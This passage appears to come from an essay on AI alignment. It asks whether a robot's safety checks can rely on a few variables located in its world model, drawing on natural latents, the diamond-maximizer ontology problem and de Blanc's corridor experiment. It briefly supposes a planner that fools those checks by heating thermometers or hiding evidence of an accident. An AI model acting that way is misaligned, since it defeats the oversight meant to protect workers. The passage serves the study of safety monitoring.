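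These replies show that a guarantee could still hold despite the argument, but the robot would refuse many harmless plans. They don't explain how the classifier would detect its own uncertainty. The researchers give the example of a robot surgeon that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because the molecules in its body no longer match those in any food on Earth. Moving or rotating the dog would have been harmless, and so would mirror-imaging a diamond. To avoid refusing everything new, a classifier needs information about which changes matter to a dog. This is easier for variables that people can define without describing what everyone wants. But even an injury variable requires some of this information, because doctors did not develop their definition of injury to cover mirror-image patients.

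### Variables that different models must share

John Wentworth and David Lorell give a reason for optimism by working out conditions under which two models must share a variable, which they call a natural latent, even if the models differ in every other way. Suppose each box in the cold store has its own accurate thermometer. The store's temperature then meets two conditions, at least approximately. Anyone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one thermometer from reading another, and anyone can work out the temperature from a single thermometer.

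The proof starts with two models that make the same predictions about the thermometers. The first model has a variable A that makes the readings independent once A is known. The second has a variable B that each reading determines on its own. If B could still vary once A was known, the two readings would vary together, because each determines B. But they are independent once A is known, so A must determine B. If both variables meet both conditions, each determines the other, so they contain the same information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions that allow for small errors.

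The proof doesn't rely on the rest of either model, so it directly supports partial identification. It works best for facts that leave many traces, such as whether most people in a city are alive. A worker's back injury may leave only one trace, the worker's own complaint. A planner could also break the theorem's conditions by heating some of the thermometers or hiding the evidence of an accident. The theorem shows only that a translation exists, so somebody still has to find it.

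In 2023 Byrnes, the critic of LeCun's architecture, proposed aligning an agent using a single learned concept. Engineers would let the agent learn about the world, find the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept such as human flourishing, and edit the agent's value function so that this pattern counts as very good. They could leave every other concept uninterpreted. Byrnes called this a plan for mediocre alignment, and doubted that the concept would still guide the agent well in situations far from those in which it was learned. A safety predicate requires less of a located concept, because the predicate only has to distinguish acceptable states from unacceptable ones, while an agent that pursues the concept also depends on how the concept ranks the strangest states the agent can reach.

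### When the model changes

A variable located in an agent's model may disappear when the model changes. Arbital illustrates this with an agent that tries to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. The agent's model represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6, so the programmers define diamond as type-6 objects bound to exactly four other type-6 objects. Then the agent discovers nuclear physics, and its best model now contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no type-6 objects. People would say that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, but nobody has a general formula for translating a goal from an old model to a new one in this way.

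If the agent can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms, the simplest explanation it can find for its experimental results is a gigantic computer, built from such atoms, that simulates nuclear physics. It would then try to make diamonds outside the simulation.

A safety predicate could fail less visibly. If it forbids any state in which number 207 is above 1, and a new model no longer uses number 207, every plan will pass the check. Engineers can guard against this by treating a predicate as violated whenever its variable is missing, so that the robot stops until someone finds the variable again. This doesn't help if number 207 is still active but now tracks something else.

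Such changes don't require new physics. According to Arbital's entry, trouble can be expected as soon as an agent finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds, which is likely to happen well before it discovers new physics. Ordinary retraining can also cause them. *Social-JEPA* (2026) shows that once a JEPA predicts its latent states perfectly, applying any invertible linear map to those states leaves its training score unchanged, as long as the predictor changes to match. Two models trained separately on the same data can therefore differ by such a map.

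A short list helps here too, because carrying over one variable takes only 512 entries, while the full map between two models with 512 numbers each has 262,144. The engineers can run both models on the same recorded scenes, read the variable from the old model, and fit a readout that gives the same values in the new one. This copies any mistakes in the old readout, and it works only if the old variable is a linear function of the new model's numbers. That would probably not be true after a change as deep as the discovery of nuclear physics.

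Concepts can also split. Once the diamond agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. It could ask its programmers, but if its definition of a programmer also refers to carbon atoms, it will have trouble finding them. A commenter on Arbital's entry objects that this problem comes from writing goals directly into a model, and that an agent that learned what "programmer" means from experience could relearn it the same way under the new physics. This is a good reply to the example, and it favours keeping the procedure that found a variable over keeping the variable's location in the model. But if that procedure relied on human labels, repeating it could produce another human simulator.

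### Carrying a goal to a new model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes a way to carry a goal over automatically. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

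The method looks for a mapping φ from each new square to a probability distribution over the old squares, and a second mapping in the other direction. With good mappings, either model can simulate the other. For example, if the agent translates a new square into the old model, predicts the effect of a move there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. Both models should also give similar predictions of what the agent will see. A search program adjusts both mappings to reduce the total mismatch, measured by KL divergence.

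In the best of ten runs, each new end square mapped to the matching old one, and the new second and fourth squares mapped to the old second and third. The new middle square mapped to the old second square with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end. If it had wanted to stand in the second square instead, it would now value the middle square about half as much as the second.

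De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and movements stay the same. It is also intractable for large models, because φ has an entry for every pair of an old and a new state.

The method maps every state, although the goal uses only one of φ's four rows. If that row is for the right-hand end, the agent could have found it without the others, because it can see when it is there. The inner squares all look the same, so the agent can tell them apart only by their distance in moves from the ends, and it can't locate one without also locating its neighbours.

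### Whether three variables are easier than all of them

Judging from the corridor, the answer seems to depend on which three variables people choose. If a variable can be measured with its own instrument, as the temperature of the cold store and the robot's electricity use can, engineers can find it again after each update without interpreting anything else. Manipulation has no such instrument. To recognise it, someone has to know what a person believed, what they were told and whether it was true, so including it on the list means translating much of the rest. Injury is somewhere between the two, because a doctor can examine a worker, but only after the event.

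A short list also leaves fewer chances for error. Suppose engineers update the robot's model every week, and each time, every variable has an independent 1 per cent chance of being misidentified without anyone noticing. With 512 variables, at least one mistake in the first week is more than 99 per cent likely. With three variables, the chance is about 3 per cent in the first week, but it rises to 79 per cent over a year of updates. Keeping the yearly figure below 1 per cent would require an error rate of no more than about one in 16,000 per variable per week.

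A fuller translation would have an advantage, because its parts can be checked against one another. If the injury variable stays at zero while other variables show a worker lying still and colleagues running towards them, something is wrong. With only three unrelated variables, nobody would see the contradiction. The owners could get some of this protection by also locating a few variables that should agree with the injury variable, such as whether each worker is moving, awake and in pain, and stopping the robot whenever they disagree.
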